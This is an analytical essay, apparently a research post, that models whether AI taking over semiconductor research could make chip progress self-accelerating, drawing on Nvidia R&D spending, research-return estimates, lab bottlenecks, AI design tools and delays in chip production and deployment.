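The data for 2026 are not yet sufficient to extend the trend. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but Epoch AI had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* cites Morgan Stanley estimates of about $55,000 for a Rubin chip, 57% more than for a B300. At that price, if Rubin replaces the B300 after about a year, it has to be 2.3 times as powerful to keep performance per dollar growing at 49% a year, and nearly 2.2 times as powerful for 37%.

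Companies that rent their chips have probably not noticed much progress this year. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports an hourly price of $9.52 for a B200 in late November. At that rate, less than six months of continuous rental would cover the roughly $37,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a GB200 chip, before electricity and other costs. Rent this high reflects scarcity and could fall by half without any improvement in chips.

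Changes in which chips are sold, and to whom, will also affect average performance per dollar in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. If a tenth of all spending moved from the GB300 to chips as cheap as Google's TPU v6e, average performance per dollar would rise by 15% without any new technology. Google has also begun selling chips to other companies. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI plans to count what those customers pay, which will make the same chips look more expensive.

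### How much did research effort grow?

The boom mainly increased chip purchases. Nvidia's research spending rose 2.1-fold in two years while its revenue rose 3.5-fold, so research fell from 14% of revenue to 9%. The table converts the spending in Nvidia's financial statements into effective researchers. It uses the American graduate wage from the study by Bloom and colleagues and assumes that the wage kept growing by 3.3% a year after 2015.

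| Fiscal year ending | Research spending | Effective researchers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $8.7 billion | 72,000 |
| January 2025 | $12.9 billion | 104,000 |
| January 2026 | $18.5 billion | 144,000 |

Nvidia's research effort thus grew at a continuous rate of about 35% a year, five times the rate that recent models assume for the industry. This growth has not slowed since. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research, 58% more than a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026).

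The true increase was probably smaller. When many companies compete for a limited supply of chip engineers, their pay rises faster than the average graduate wage, and part of a bigger budget goes on higher salaries for the same people. Nvidia also spends research money on software, networking and gaming, which does little to improve the price-performance of AI chips.

Nvidia is also only one of many companies whose research goes into a new chip. Suppose the industry spent about $100 billion on research in 2022, as *GATE* assumes, and every other company kept increasing its research effort by 7% a year. Nvidia's expansion would then have raised growth in the industry's research effort to only about 10% a year. If the industry spent half as much in 2022, growth would have been 12 or 13%.

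The actual increase in research effort depends on the budgets of AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, ASML and the memory makers, which together exceed Nvidia's, and on how much of their research helps AI chips. Broadcom also sells software, and a memory maker may move engineers from phone memory to HBM without increasing its budget. Effort on AI chips could therefore have grown much more than the industry's total. Research effort is plausibly between about 10% above the old trend, if we count the whole industry, and roughly double the trend, if effort on AI chips grew like Nvidia's budget.

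### What the equation predicts

In the equation for progress, a sudden doubling of research effort at first multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, whatever the value of β.

The table applies this to a baseline of 37% a year. It assumes that research improves chips without delay.

| Research effort compared with its trend | Growth if λ = 0.2 | Growth if λ = 0.4 | Growth if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% above | 38% | 39% | 41% |
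| 50% above | 41% | 45% | 60% |
| Double | 44% | 51% | 88% |

The first row shows why the boom may be a weak test. If research effort across the industry is only 10% above its trend, even a λ of 1 adds four percentage points to growth. Epoch AI's interval is thirty points wide, so an effect this small would be undetectable.

The record is more informative if effort on AI chips did double. The estimated growth of 49% would then imply a λ of about 0.34, close to the 0.4 that *GATE* uses. The top of the interval, 66%, would imply a λ of 0.7, and the bottom would imply that extra research had no effect. If the GB300 is counted at its 8-bit speed, growth was 40% and λ would be about 0.1. Only doubled effort with a λ near 1 looks unlikely, because it predicts growth of 88%.

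These results provide little evidence about r. With λ at 1 and effort at twice its trend, growth would start at 88% and fall after a year to 80% if r is 4.5, or to 73% if r is 2. With λ at 0.4, growth in the two cases would differ by less than one percentage point after a year. Research problems get harder only as chips improve, so it takes many years for growth under a high r to look different from growth under a moderate one.

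The boom therefore does not refute the high estimates of r, though it could seem to. Dividing the continuous growth rate of chip quality since 2023, 40%, by the growth rate of research effort gives 4 if effort grew by 10% a year, but only 1.1 if it grew by 35% a year, as at Nvidia. The second figure would be low because effort had just jumped, which lowers this ratio whenever λ is below r. It would not mean that returns had fallen permanently.

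A low λ would still matter for the chip-technology loop. If doubling the number of human researchers barely speeds up progress, doubling the number of AI researchers might not speed it up much either. Even if the loop were above its threshold, it could take a long time to accelerate noticeably.

### Why the effect may not have arrived yet

The least realistic assumption in the calculation above is that research improves chips immediately. SemiAnalysis was already writing about Nvidia's plans for the B100, an early Blackwell chip, in October 2023, less than a year after the boom began. TSMC makes Blackwell on 4NP, a custom version of the 5nm generation that entered volume production in 2020. The transistors in the chips behind the 2025 jump therefore come mostly from research that companies funded before the boom, and the extra money could have helped only the later stages of the design.

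If research takes three years to reach customers, the chips sold between 2023 and 2025 reflect research done between 2020 and 2022. The equation then predicts no acceleration from 2023 to 2025, whatever the value of λ. The research that Nvidia did in its fiscal year 2026 would start to reach customers around 2028. Work on new manufacturing processes takes longer than chip design, so its effect would come even later.

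This delay also undermines the low estimates of λ. If growth stayed near its old rate because the new research had not yet affected chips, then a λ of 1 fits the record as well as a λ of 0.1. The 2025 doubling can't be evidence for a high λ either, since most of the research behind it was done too early to reflect the boom.

A decisive test needs data on research effort at the same companies before and after 2022, with separate figures for AI chips, other processors, memory and manufacturing. Output should be measured as performance per dollar of production cost, in a fixed number format, for chips released between 2026 and about 2030. Including or excluding one chip generation at the end of the period would distort a six-year trend less than half as much as it distorts a three-year trend.

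Comparing different kinds of chips would also help. Demand has drawn engineers and money to AI chips, while other processors have probably gained much less. If AI chips start improving faster than their past trend several years after their research budgets rose above trend, and other chips made in the same factories do not, λ is well above zero. If both kinds continue on their old trends, the extra researchers have mostly been getting in one another's way.

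## Would AI researchers get the returns that human researchers got?

Doubling the number of AI researchers may speed up chip progress less than the historical record suggests. The researchers might get in one another's way, and they would supply only the thinking. The r of about 5 measures what the industry got for all its research spending, which also paid for laboratories, test wafers and pilot lines (small production lines where engineers try out a new process). When companies expanded their research, they bought more of all of these. If the amount of thinking doubles while the laboratories stay the same, chip quality should double fewer than five times.

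### What chip research budgets pay for

The table shows how companies in an American government survey divided their research spending in 2022. The shares are calculated from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*.

| | Makers of chips and other electronic components | Makers of chipmaking machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, including shares and temporary workers | 63.6% | 57.0% |
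| Materials and supplies | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Equipment, leases and depreciation | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Licences, services and other costs | 20.1% | 21.7% |

In 2021 the staff shares were slightly higher, at 66% and 58%. Davidson and colleagues guessed in 2025 that thinking makes up 60% of hardware research, which is close to the share that companies spend on staff.

These figures leave out companies' purchases of buildings and machines for research, which the survey counts separately. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics puts these purchases at $5.0 billion for chipmakers in 2021, on top of $47.4 billion of ordinary research spending. Adding them lowers the staff share from 66% to 59%, though this counts some equipment twice, because ordinary spending already includes depreciation.

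Not all research staff do mainly mental work, either. Researchers and their managers make up 86% of research employees at chipmakers but only 57% at machinery makers, where the other 43% are technicians. If every research employee cost the same, researchers and their managers would account for 56% of research spending at chipmakers and 33% at machinery makers. They probably earn more than technicians, which would raise both figures, but they also spend some of their time in the laboratory.

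The survey covers only work done in the United States, so it misses most of what TSMC, Samsung and ASML do. The two cases below give thinking a weight of 70%, a little more than the staff share, to allow for design software and computing time. This weight probably overstates how much AI could contribute.

### If more thinking can replace experiments

Suppose that thinking and physical work combine like this:

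E = C^0.7 × P^0.3

C is the amount of cognitive work and P is the amount of physical work, and both start at 1. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which more of one input can always make up for less of the other.

If C doubles and P stays fixed, research effort rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or 1.62. Chip quality doubles five times for each doubling of effort, so it doubles 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 times for each doubling of thinking. This value of r is still far above the self-acceleration threshold. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, each doubling of chip quality takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, compared with 0.57 times when research needs only thinking. If the first doubling takes two years, a hundredfold improvement takes 6.1 years instead of 4.6.

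Manufacturing research is closer to the threshold. The spending of TSMC and its suppliers gave an r of about 3, and researchers' pay may be as little as a third of research costs at machinery makers. Multiplying the two gives about 1, which is the threshold. The figures come from different groups of companies, but they suggest that AI could well accelerate chip design without accelerating the work that makes transistors smaller.

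The Cobb-Douglas formula is also hard to believe when the two inputs get far out of balance. It implies that a company could make a thousandth as many test wafers and keep the same pace of progress by doing 19 times as much thinking.

### If every idea needs a test

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case and 0 when two inputs are useful only in a fixed proportion, like engines and propellers. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

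E = 1 / (0.7/C + 0.3/P)

If P stays at 1, the term 0.3/P stays at 0.3. Even with unlimited thinking, total research effort, E, can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times its starting level.

A company could partly overcome this limit by using the money it saves on thinking to pay for more laboratories. The last column of the table shows the best it could do with a constant total budget. The limit rises to 11-fold, because the company eventually spends its whole budget on physical work.

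| Thinking gets cheaper by | Research effort if thinking replaces experiments easily | If the two are complements and laboratories stay fixed | If the two are complements and savings go to laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 10 times | 5.0-fold | 2.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 100 times | 25-fold | 3.3-fold | 7.3-fold |
| 1,000 times | 126-fold | 3.3-fold | 9.6-fold |
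| Free | no limit | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |

If thinking and laboratories are complements, the chip-technology loop can't keep accelerating. At first, 1% more thinking adds 0.7% to research effort, but this gain shrinks as laboratories become the bottleneck. By the time chips are 9.3 times as good, it has fallen to 0.2%, just enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems when β is 0.2. Growth peaks at that point, at 1.7 times its starting rate, and then declines.

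But the decline is slow. With fixed laboratories, growth doesn't fall below its starting rate until chips are about 400 times as good, which is beyond the hundredfold improvement that Forethought estimates is possible for the present kind of chip. That hundredfold improvement takes 10.5 years if the first doubling takes two, compared with 13.3 years at the steady pace of Moore's law. If the historical r is 3 instead of 5, growth falls below its starting rate after a 30-fold improvement. So even without a runaway loop, the industry could see a decade or so of faster progress.

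The two formulas give similar results for a doubling of thinking but very different results for a thousandfold increase. Historical data can't show which is right, because companies expanded staff and laboratories together. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that data are lacking on which research tasks will stay hard to automate and how strongly they would hold back progress. Company accounts could eventually provide a clue about which formula is right. If thinking and experiments are complements, the share of research money spent on thinking should fall as thinking gets cheaper, while in the Cobb-Douglas case it should stay the same.

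### Can AI take over the bottlenecks too?

The calculation with complements assumes that the division of labour never changes. Davidson and colleagues (2026) reply that AI would keep taking over new tasks, moving each one from the scarce side of research to the abundant side. If this happens quickly enough, their threshold for explosive growth still applies.

With an r of 5, progress accelerates as long as 1% more thinking adds at least 0.2% to research effort. By the formula above, the weight of everything AI can't do would have to fall from 30% to below about 4% by the time chips are a hundred times as good and AI does a hundred times as much thinking. For that to happen, robots would have to run most of the laboratory, or simulations would have to replace most of its experiments.

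The reply fails if there are tasks that AI can never take over. If those tasks make up 5% of research, total research effort can never exceed 20 times its starting level, and if they make up 1%, it can never exceed 100 times. Acceleration must therefore end eventually, but the limit may not matter much before then. If the share were 1% from the start, progress would keep accelerating until chips were about 400 times as good. For the present kind of chip, the important question is whether the share AI cannot do is closer to 1% or to 30% when AI takes over the thinking.

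Better chips don't automatically reduce the share of research tasks that only humans can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as depending on efficiency, which increases the number of AI researchers, and on capability, which raises the limit on what they can achieve. If AI gets better at the tasks it already does but the share that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, humans become the limiting factor and growth slows. In the chip-technology loop, a better chip increases the number of AI researchers. To extend what they can do, a developer has to use some of the new computing power to train a more capable system and, for laboratory work, also build robots.

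### How many researchers can work at once?

Research might hit a limit even if AI could do all of it. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams doing identical work learn no more than one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that extra researchers help only if a project can give them different useful tasks, let them work at the same time and combine their results.

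The parallel-work exponent λ puts no upper limit on the speed of progress. Even when λ is low, each further doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, so enough researchers could make it arbitrarily fast. Trammell considers this implausible. However many of today's engineers a robot factory hires, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again.

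Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", which is anything that helps people or AI systems divide work and combine the results. Examples are an accurate simulator of a production line, which lets engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Progress then depends on research effort or the ceiling, whichever is lower.

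What happens after automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, it makes no difference, and the usual threshold applies.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but more gradually.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth does not keep accelerating.

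To put numbers on this for chips, suppose that the ceiling rises in proportion to H^a. When the ceiling is what limits progress, the growth rate of chip quality is

growth rate of H = H^(aλ−β)

With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, progress accelerates if a is above 0.2, meaning that the ceiling doubles more than once for every five doublings of chip quality. This condition is easier to meet than Trammell's general description suggests, because chip problems have got harder much more slowly than chips have got better. If a is 0.5, each doubling of chip quality takes 0.81 times as long as the last. If a is 0.1, each takes 1.07 times as long, so progress slows even though r is 5.

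Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. The chip industry's research effort grew by about 7% a year, so companies had decades to learn how to organize larger teams. In a fully automated loop, the number of AI researchers would grow at least five times as fast. A limit on how many researchers can be used productively could then become the main constraint, though it never mattered before, and an r estimated from the slow expansion would not reflect it.

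### Experiments that have to wait for one another

Manufacturing research has many steps that must run in sequence. A wafer goes through its processing steps in a fixed order, and engineers often cannot tell whether an early change worked until the later steps are finished. Then they decide what to try next.

Suppose a new process needs eight rounds of test wafers. Each round takes three months in the factory, followed by three months in which engineers study the results and plan the next round, so development takes four years. If AI did all the analysis and planning instantly, development would take two years. Adding more AI researchers would then shorten it only if they found a way to use fewer rounds or process wafers faster.

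AI researchers might find a way to reduce the number of rounds. Engineers can test many variants in the same round, and better predictions could help them choose more informative ones. If that cut the number of rounds from eight to four, development would take one year. However, testing more variants takes more wafers and more time on expensive machines, so the company could finish sooner only by paying for more physical research.

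Such waits help explain why Intel's 10nm process was still more than a year from volume production after the company understood its yield problems.

Chip design has fewer of these waits. An engineer can test a new circuit on a computer, and a company with enough computing power can test thousands of versions at once. But some calculations have to finish before others can start. Trammell notes that more hardware lets researchers run more experiments at once, but that shortening each experiment requires faster chips. The chip-technology loop produces faster chips, but since about 2004 the industry has increased the number of calculations a chip does at once much more than the speed at which it does calculations that must run in order.

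### Where AI researchers could do better than people

So far these limits treat an AI researcher as a human researcher without hands. AI might also use the same laboratories better.

New researchers need years of training, which is especially slow in chip research, where, as Forethought notes, individual specialists hold much of the know-how and pass it on to apprentices. AI systems can all start with the same knowledge, begin work immediately and share their results in full. Trammell expects that this could greatly raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work together, though this alone would raise it only once.

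Before AI can share specialists' knowledge, someone has to record it. *Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta and academics, describes how much chip teams never write down, such as why they allowed an exception to a timing rule or how they got round a power problem in a particular process. When engineers leave, their colleagues may still remember some of this, but an AI system can't use any of it. AI developers could train on billions of lines of open-source software, but chip companies keep most of their designs and test records secret, so public data won't fill the gap. Without that knowledge, AI researchers may repeat experiments that companies have already paid for.

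AI researchers would also be uniform in quality. When a field hires quickly, the newest recruits may be less able than the people already there, but the millionth copy of an AI system is as good as the first. However, every copy is likely to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Similar variety among chipmakers let TSMC and Samsung avoid Intel's mistakes at 10nm. Trammell expects developers to make AI teams more diverse over time, perhaps more diverse than human teams.

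Better judgement could matter more than the number of researchers. An AI that was better than people at choosing what to test would learn more from each wafer. The calculations above leave this out because they treat better chips only as a source of more researchers.

Simulation is the most direct way to reduce laboratory work, because it replaces physical experiments with computing. If a model of an etching machine predicts the shape of a hole accurately enough, engineers don't have to etch it. Better chips make such models cheaper to run, so the loop could reduce its own need for experiments. But engineers still need experiments to build and check the models, especially for new materials and smaller features, where old data are least useful. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), an essay on AI in hardware design, makes the related point that a quick estimate of a circuit's performance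 can be accurate on average and still mislead designers if its errors are largest near the boundary between designs that work and designs that don't.

### What AI does in chip research today

AI already helps with much of chip design. The oldest well-known example, and the most disputed, is Google's AlphaChip, which learns by trial and error where to place the large blocks of a chip. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. In 2023, a group at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the system and found that an older search method and a commercial program generally did better. Google's researchers objected that the group had not first trained the system on other chips and had given it much less computing power.

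*Nature* investigated the complaints and kept the paper, adding an addendum in 2024. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its own AI chips. This shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but outsiders can't tell how much worse the chips would have been with other software. Both sides were comparing automatic methods, so even if Google's were clearly better, that would show an improvement in one step of design, not that AI had replaced a large share of chip researchers.

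Newer systems use language models and cover more of the process. They write the code that describes a circuit, create tests for it, look for the causes of failures and operate the older programs that turn code into a layout. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell design software, all offer AI agents. The companies mean different things by "autonomous", and the agents still depend on the established programs to check their work. In September 2026, Synopsys announced seven specialized agents, due for general release by the end of the year (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). A week later, OpenAI and Synopsys announced plans for a model built to operate chip-design software (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous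 chip design*).

Vendors claim large gains. Synopsys reports that AI can produce checked circuit code, which is one part of the work, up to 50 times as fast. Wang warns that such figures come from selected tasks with different starting points and different standards for a finished result. The figures can't be combined, and they don't measure how much sooner a company gets its chip.

A calculation in Wang's essay shows how a large speedup in one task can have a much smaller effect on the whole job. Suppose that writing the code takes 20 units of time, review takes 10 and checking takes 70. If AI writes code 20 times as fast, the total falls from 100 units to 81, so the whole job is only 1.23 times as fast. If engineers could also reuse three quarters of their earlier checks, and keeping track of them took 4 units, the total would fall to 32.5 and the job would be about three times as fast.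 Wang chose these numbers as an illustration, but when checking takes most of the time, a tool that speeds it up may help more than one that writes code.

Mistakes are costly in this field. In a 2024 survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects worked properly in their first manufactured version, and 75% ran late. A software vendor sponsored the survey and the companies reported their own results, so the figures are rough. Still, they suggest that AI could save physical research, since each error it finds on a computer could spare a company another round of manufacturing.

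AI could also add errors. Lee and colleagues report that some engineers use AI to produce both a design and its tests, although good practice keeps these separate. If the AI misreads the specification, it can make the same mistake in both, and the faulty design passes. They also report that designers sometimes can't explain why an AI's solution works. Having a second AI check the design may not help much if both systems tend to miss the same errors.

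Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) says OpenAI and Broadcom designed Jalapeño, an AI chip, and sent it for manufacturing in about nine months. It also says AI is cutting the usual design time from 18–24 months to less than a year. The article recommends types of start-up to investors, so it may be biased towards optimism. Broadcom also has long experience with AI chips and could reuse earlier work. We would need to know how long the same team would have taken without AI to tell how much AI contributed.

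Investors expect more. According to Huxiu, they valued Ricursive, a start-up founded by AlphaChip's creators, at $4 billion in an early funding round. Early academic benchmarks tested whether a model could write a single piece of circuit code, while newer ones also test whether it can repair faults in existing designs and take a design from its specification to a physical layout. Wang finds that even the newer benchmarks don't show whether AI helps a team finish a working chip sooner.

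There is less evidence for manufacturing. Chipmakers have long used machine learning to find defects in images of wafers and to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment. This can raise yield, but it mostly helps run existing processes better. There are few public measurements of how much AI speeds up developing new ones.

Chan and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. No chip company seems to have published a similar figure. If an r of 5 means that AI has to do a fifth of all hardware research for progress to accelerate, and staff account for 65% of the cost, AI would have to take over about 31% of the staff's work. With an r of 3, it would have to take over about half. Most of the new tools are for design. If design made up half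 of the staff's work and AI did nothing in manufacturing research, AI would have to do about 62% of design work even with an r of 5.

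## How soon does a better chip raise the computing power AI can use?

Even if AI did most of the world's chip research, it would gain no computing power from a discovery until a factory had made chips that use it. By contrast, a developer that finds a way to run an AI model with half the computing power can install the new software on every chip it already owns and run twice as many copies. Some software improvements require training a new model, but Forethought estimates that this takes only about three months.

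A discovery that doubles chip quality improves only new chips, while AI researchers run on the installed base, meaning all the AI chips in use, old and new. So there is a delay before factories make the first improved chips, and another before those chips make up much of the installed base.

The second delay is easier to calculate. If nobody builds extra factories in response to the discovery, factories make as many chips as they would have anyway, but each chip does more.

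### Replacing the installed base

Total computing capacity changes from year to year like this:

capacity next year = (1 − δ) × capacity this year + spending × chip quality

The depreciation rate, δ (delta), is the share of capacity lost each year because chips fail or their owners switch them off. Chip quality is FLOP/s per dollar, so the last term is the computing power of the year's new chips.

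Suppose first that spending is constant, capacity is steady at 100 units, and a share δ = 20% of capacity drops out each year. New chips then add 20 units a year, replacing the 20 lost. If chip quality doubles, the same spending adds 40 units a year. Capacity is 80 + 40 = 120 after one year and 136 after two. It approaches 200, where the yearly loss is also 40. Half of the gain arrives after 3.1 years and 90% after about ten.

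Now suppose that capacity was already growing 2.5-fold a year, and ignore depreciation. Without the discovery, it would rise from 100 units to 250 in a year, so 150 units, or 60%, would be less than a year old. If chip quality doubles at the start of the year, the new chips provide 300 units instead of 150. Capacity reaches 400 units, 60% more than it would have been. Half of the eventual gain arrives in nine months.

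Both cases follow from one formula. If capacity would otherwise grow by a factor of G each year, then

share of the eventual gain after t years = 1 − ((1 − δ) / G)^t

The table shows how long the first half of the gain takes.

| Capacity lost each year | Spending and chip quality constant before the discovery | Capacity already growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | 8 months |
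| 20% | 3.1 years | 7 months |
| 33% | 1.7 years | 6 months |

How long chips last matters a lot when production is flat, because new chips then mostly replace old ones. It matters less when production grows quickly, because old chips soon become a small part of the total even if nobody retires them.

### How new are today's AI chips?

AI chips are now much closer to the fast case. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further recently, but Epoch AI finds that this apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

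Total capacity has grown at a similar pace. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports the total in January 2026, counting each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s needed to match it. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled during 2025, so at least two thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old.

Capacity to run AI agents, which matters most for automated research, has grown faster still. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that 4.6-fold rise with a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity measured by 8-bit arithmetic. If the old chips neither improved nor left service, the chips added that year must have done about 2.25 times as much agent work per unit of 8-bit computing capacity as the older ones, an improvement that FLOP/s alone would not capture.

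Nvidia's Blackwell generation shows how quickly a new product can spread. In Epoch AI's sales data, these chips' share of all spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 60% in the second quarter of 2025 and 79% in the fourth. Multiplying spending by performance per dollar gives the computing power sold. After five quarters of sales, Blackwell chips made up 48% of the total since the start of 2023, or 43% if the GB300 is counted at its 8-bit speed to exclude the gain from 4-bit numbers.

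These are sales figures, and a chip that has been sold may not be running yet because it also needs a building, power and cooling. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models, but they warn that data centre construction could delay its use.

They also treat high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in making AI chips. With existing factories, this bottleneck can shrink the gain from a better processor. Suppose a new chip is twice as fast but needs 1.5 times as much of this memory. If memory factories are already at full capacity, chipmakers can produce only two thirds as many new chips as old ones, so the computing power they produce each year rises by a third instead of doubling.

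Rapid sales growth can also exaggerate how much chips have improved. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose about 65% in one quarter of 2026, and their total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore only about 21% more powerful, and most of the increase came from making more chips.

Such growth can't continue forever, especially with a fixed number of factories. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which accounts for less than half of the 2.5-fold growth on a logarithmic scale. Higher spending accounts for the rest. If spending stopped growing while chips kept improving at that rate, capacity would eventually grow by 49% a year. With 20% depreciation, a further doubling of chip quality would then deliver half of its gain in 1.1 years. The installed base would respond more slowly than it does now, but still much faster than with no growth.

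### How long do AI chips stay in service?

There is little direct evidence on when owners retire AI chips, so the 20% used above is only an assumption. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction. This mainly reflects growth in the total, so it doesn't show that chips last four years. Total computing power from Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, a generation that made up the whole stock when its production ended would fall below half within ten months, even if every chip kept working.

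A chip's resale value is also a poor guide to how long it will stay in use. A chip may lose half its market price when a better one appears, but it still calculates as fast as before. Its owner has a reason to keep it running as long as its work is worth more than the cost of its electricity, cooling and space.

A shortage of electricity could change that. Between Nvidia's P100 and GB300, performance per watt improved at a continuous rate of 42% a year. At that rate, a new chip does about five times as much work per watt as one made four years earlier. The owner of a full data centre that can't get more power could therefore multiply its computing capacity by replacing chips that still work. This would raise δ, but it would also bring better technology into use sooner. If power were plentiful and chips scarce, the owner would do better to keep the old chips running alongside the new ones.

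### From a discovery to the first chips

How long a discovery takes to reach production depends on the kind of discovery. The ranges in the table come from a few cases, not systematic measurements, and are timed from different starting points.

| Kind of advance | What has to happen before chips go on sale | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| New design on an existing process | Manufacturing, packaging and testing | Less than a year after engineers finish the design |
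| New process node | Test wafers, new equipment and work on yield | 3–7 years after planning begins |
| New lithography tool | Building and installing machines, then developing a process that uses them | 3 years or more after the first machine arrives |
| New material | Making it reliable in mass production and fitting it into a process | 4 years or more after it works in a laboratory |

A new chip design is the quickest improvement to put into use because the factory already has suitable machines and staff who know how to use them. Forethought says manufacturers can often start producing a new design immediately. The chips still have to go through every manufacturing step, and Epoch AI finds that companies usually sell finished AI chips weeks or months after making or assembling the main parts.

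A new process node takes longer, and people can easily underestimate how much longer. Forethought allows months for integrating new technology into factories, which may be reasonable for the last step. But in 2012 Intel planned to have 10nm processors in three years, and it took nearly seven. Even when a process works, AI chips may not use it immediately. TSMC began volume production at 3nm at the end of 2022, but Nvidia's first AI chips on that generation, Rubin, didn't begin shipping until 2026. That gap was partly a commercial choice, so a company in more of a hurry could have shortened it.

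Most of the work on a lithography tool comes after its invention. Researchers first printed patterns with extreme ultraviolet light in the 1980s, and Samsung put it into production in 2018. ASML delivered the first of its latest type of machine to Intel at the end of 2023, but Intel plans to use it for its 14A node, which is still not in volume production.

New materials can take just as long. In 2003, Intel announced that it had built fast transistors with a new insulating material, and in 2007 it began selling processors that used a hafnium-based version. That took four years even though Intel had its own factories, and many promising materials never leave the laboratory.

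The fastest route could provide a useful gain on its own. Nvidia's H100 and GB300 both use versions of TSMC's 5nm technology, but the GB300 delivers 2.9 times the performance per dollar. The gain falls to about 1.9-fold if the GB300 is counted at its 8-bit speed, and lower profit margins may explain part of that smaller gain. The rest came from changes that didn't require smaller transistors. Design alone probably couldn't keep delivering such gains for many generations.

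### What a delay does to acceleration

The threshold for self-acceleration assumes that AI researchers can use each discovery immediately. If a discovery takes τ (tau) years to reach the chips they run on, the growth rate of chip technology at time t becomes

growth rate of H at t = H(t − τ)^λ × H(t)^(−β)

H now stands for the best technology anyone has discovered, whether or not factories use it yet. The number of AI researchers depends on the older technology in the chips they run on, H(t − τ), but the difficulty of their problems depends on everything discovered so far.

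The table shows how many years it takes for newly made chips to become 10 and 100 times as good as those on sale when AI took over chip research. It uses λ = 1 and β = 0.2, which give r = 5. The calculation assumes that chips were improving at a continuous rate of 35% a year before AI took over, doubling in quality about every two years, and that chips based on earlier human discoveries keep arriving during the delay. It also assumes that all AI researchers run on the newest chips, so it leaves out the time needed to replace chips already in use.

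| Delay before production | 10 times as good | 100 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 1 year | 4.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 2 years | 5.0 years | 7.1 years |
| 4 years | 6.0 years | 8.9 years |
| No acceleration (35% a year, continuous) | 6.6 years | 13.2 years |

With a two-year delay, AI runs for the first two years on chips based on discoveries people made before it took over the research. Its own discoveries then begin to help, and progress accelerates, but more gradually than without the delay. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold improvement takes six months without a delay and two years with the two-year delay, compared with 6.6 years at the old pace. A high r therefore makes eventual acceleration likely, but does not make it sudden.

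With a four-year delay, which is plausible for manufacturing technology, progress barely accelerates at first. Chips become 10 times as good only about seven months sooner than at the old pace. The larger difference comes later, when the present kind of chip may be near its limits.

The installed base slows acceleration further. Suppose that production follows discovery immediately and spending is constant, but AI researchers run on all the chips in use. If chip quality grows steadily at a rate g, capacity settles at

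K = H / (g + δ)

K is total capacity, and g and δ are continuous rates. Faster progress raises g, so K is smaller relative to H, because more of the installed base is out of date. Research effort now depends on K instead of H, which makes the growth rate K^λ × H^(−β). When g is much larger than δ, this works out, apart from a constant, as

growth rate of H = H^((λ−β)/(1+λ))

The exponent is still positive whenever λ is larger than β, so the threshold for r is still 1. But when λ is 1, the exponent is half as large as before. If β is 0.2, each doubling of chip quality eventually takes 0.76 times as long as the last, compared with 0.57 times as long when AI runs only on the newest chips.

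### Could AI shorten the delays?

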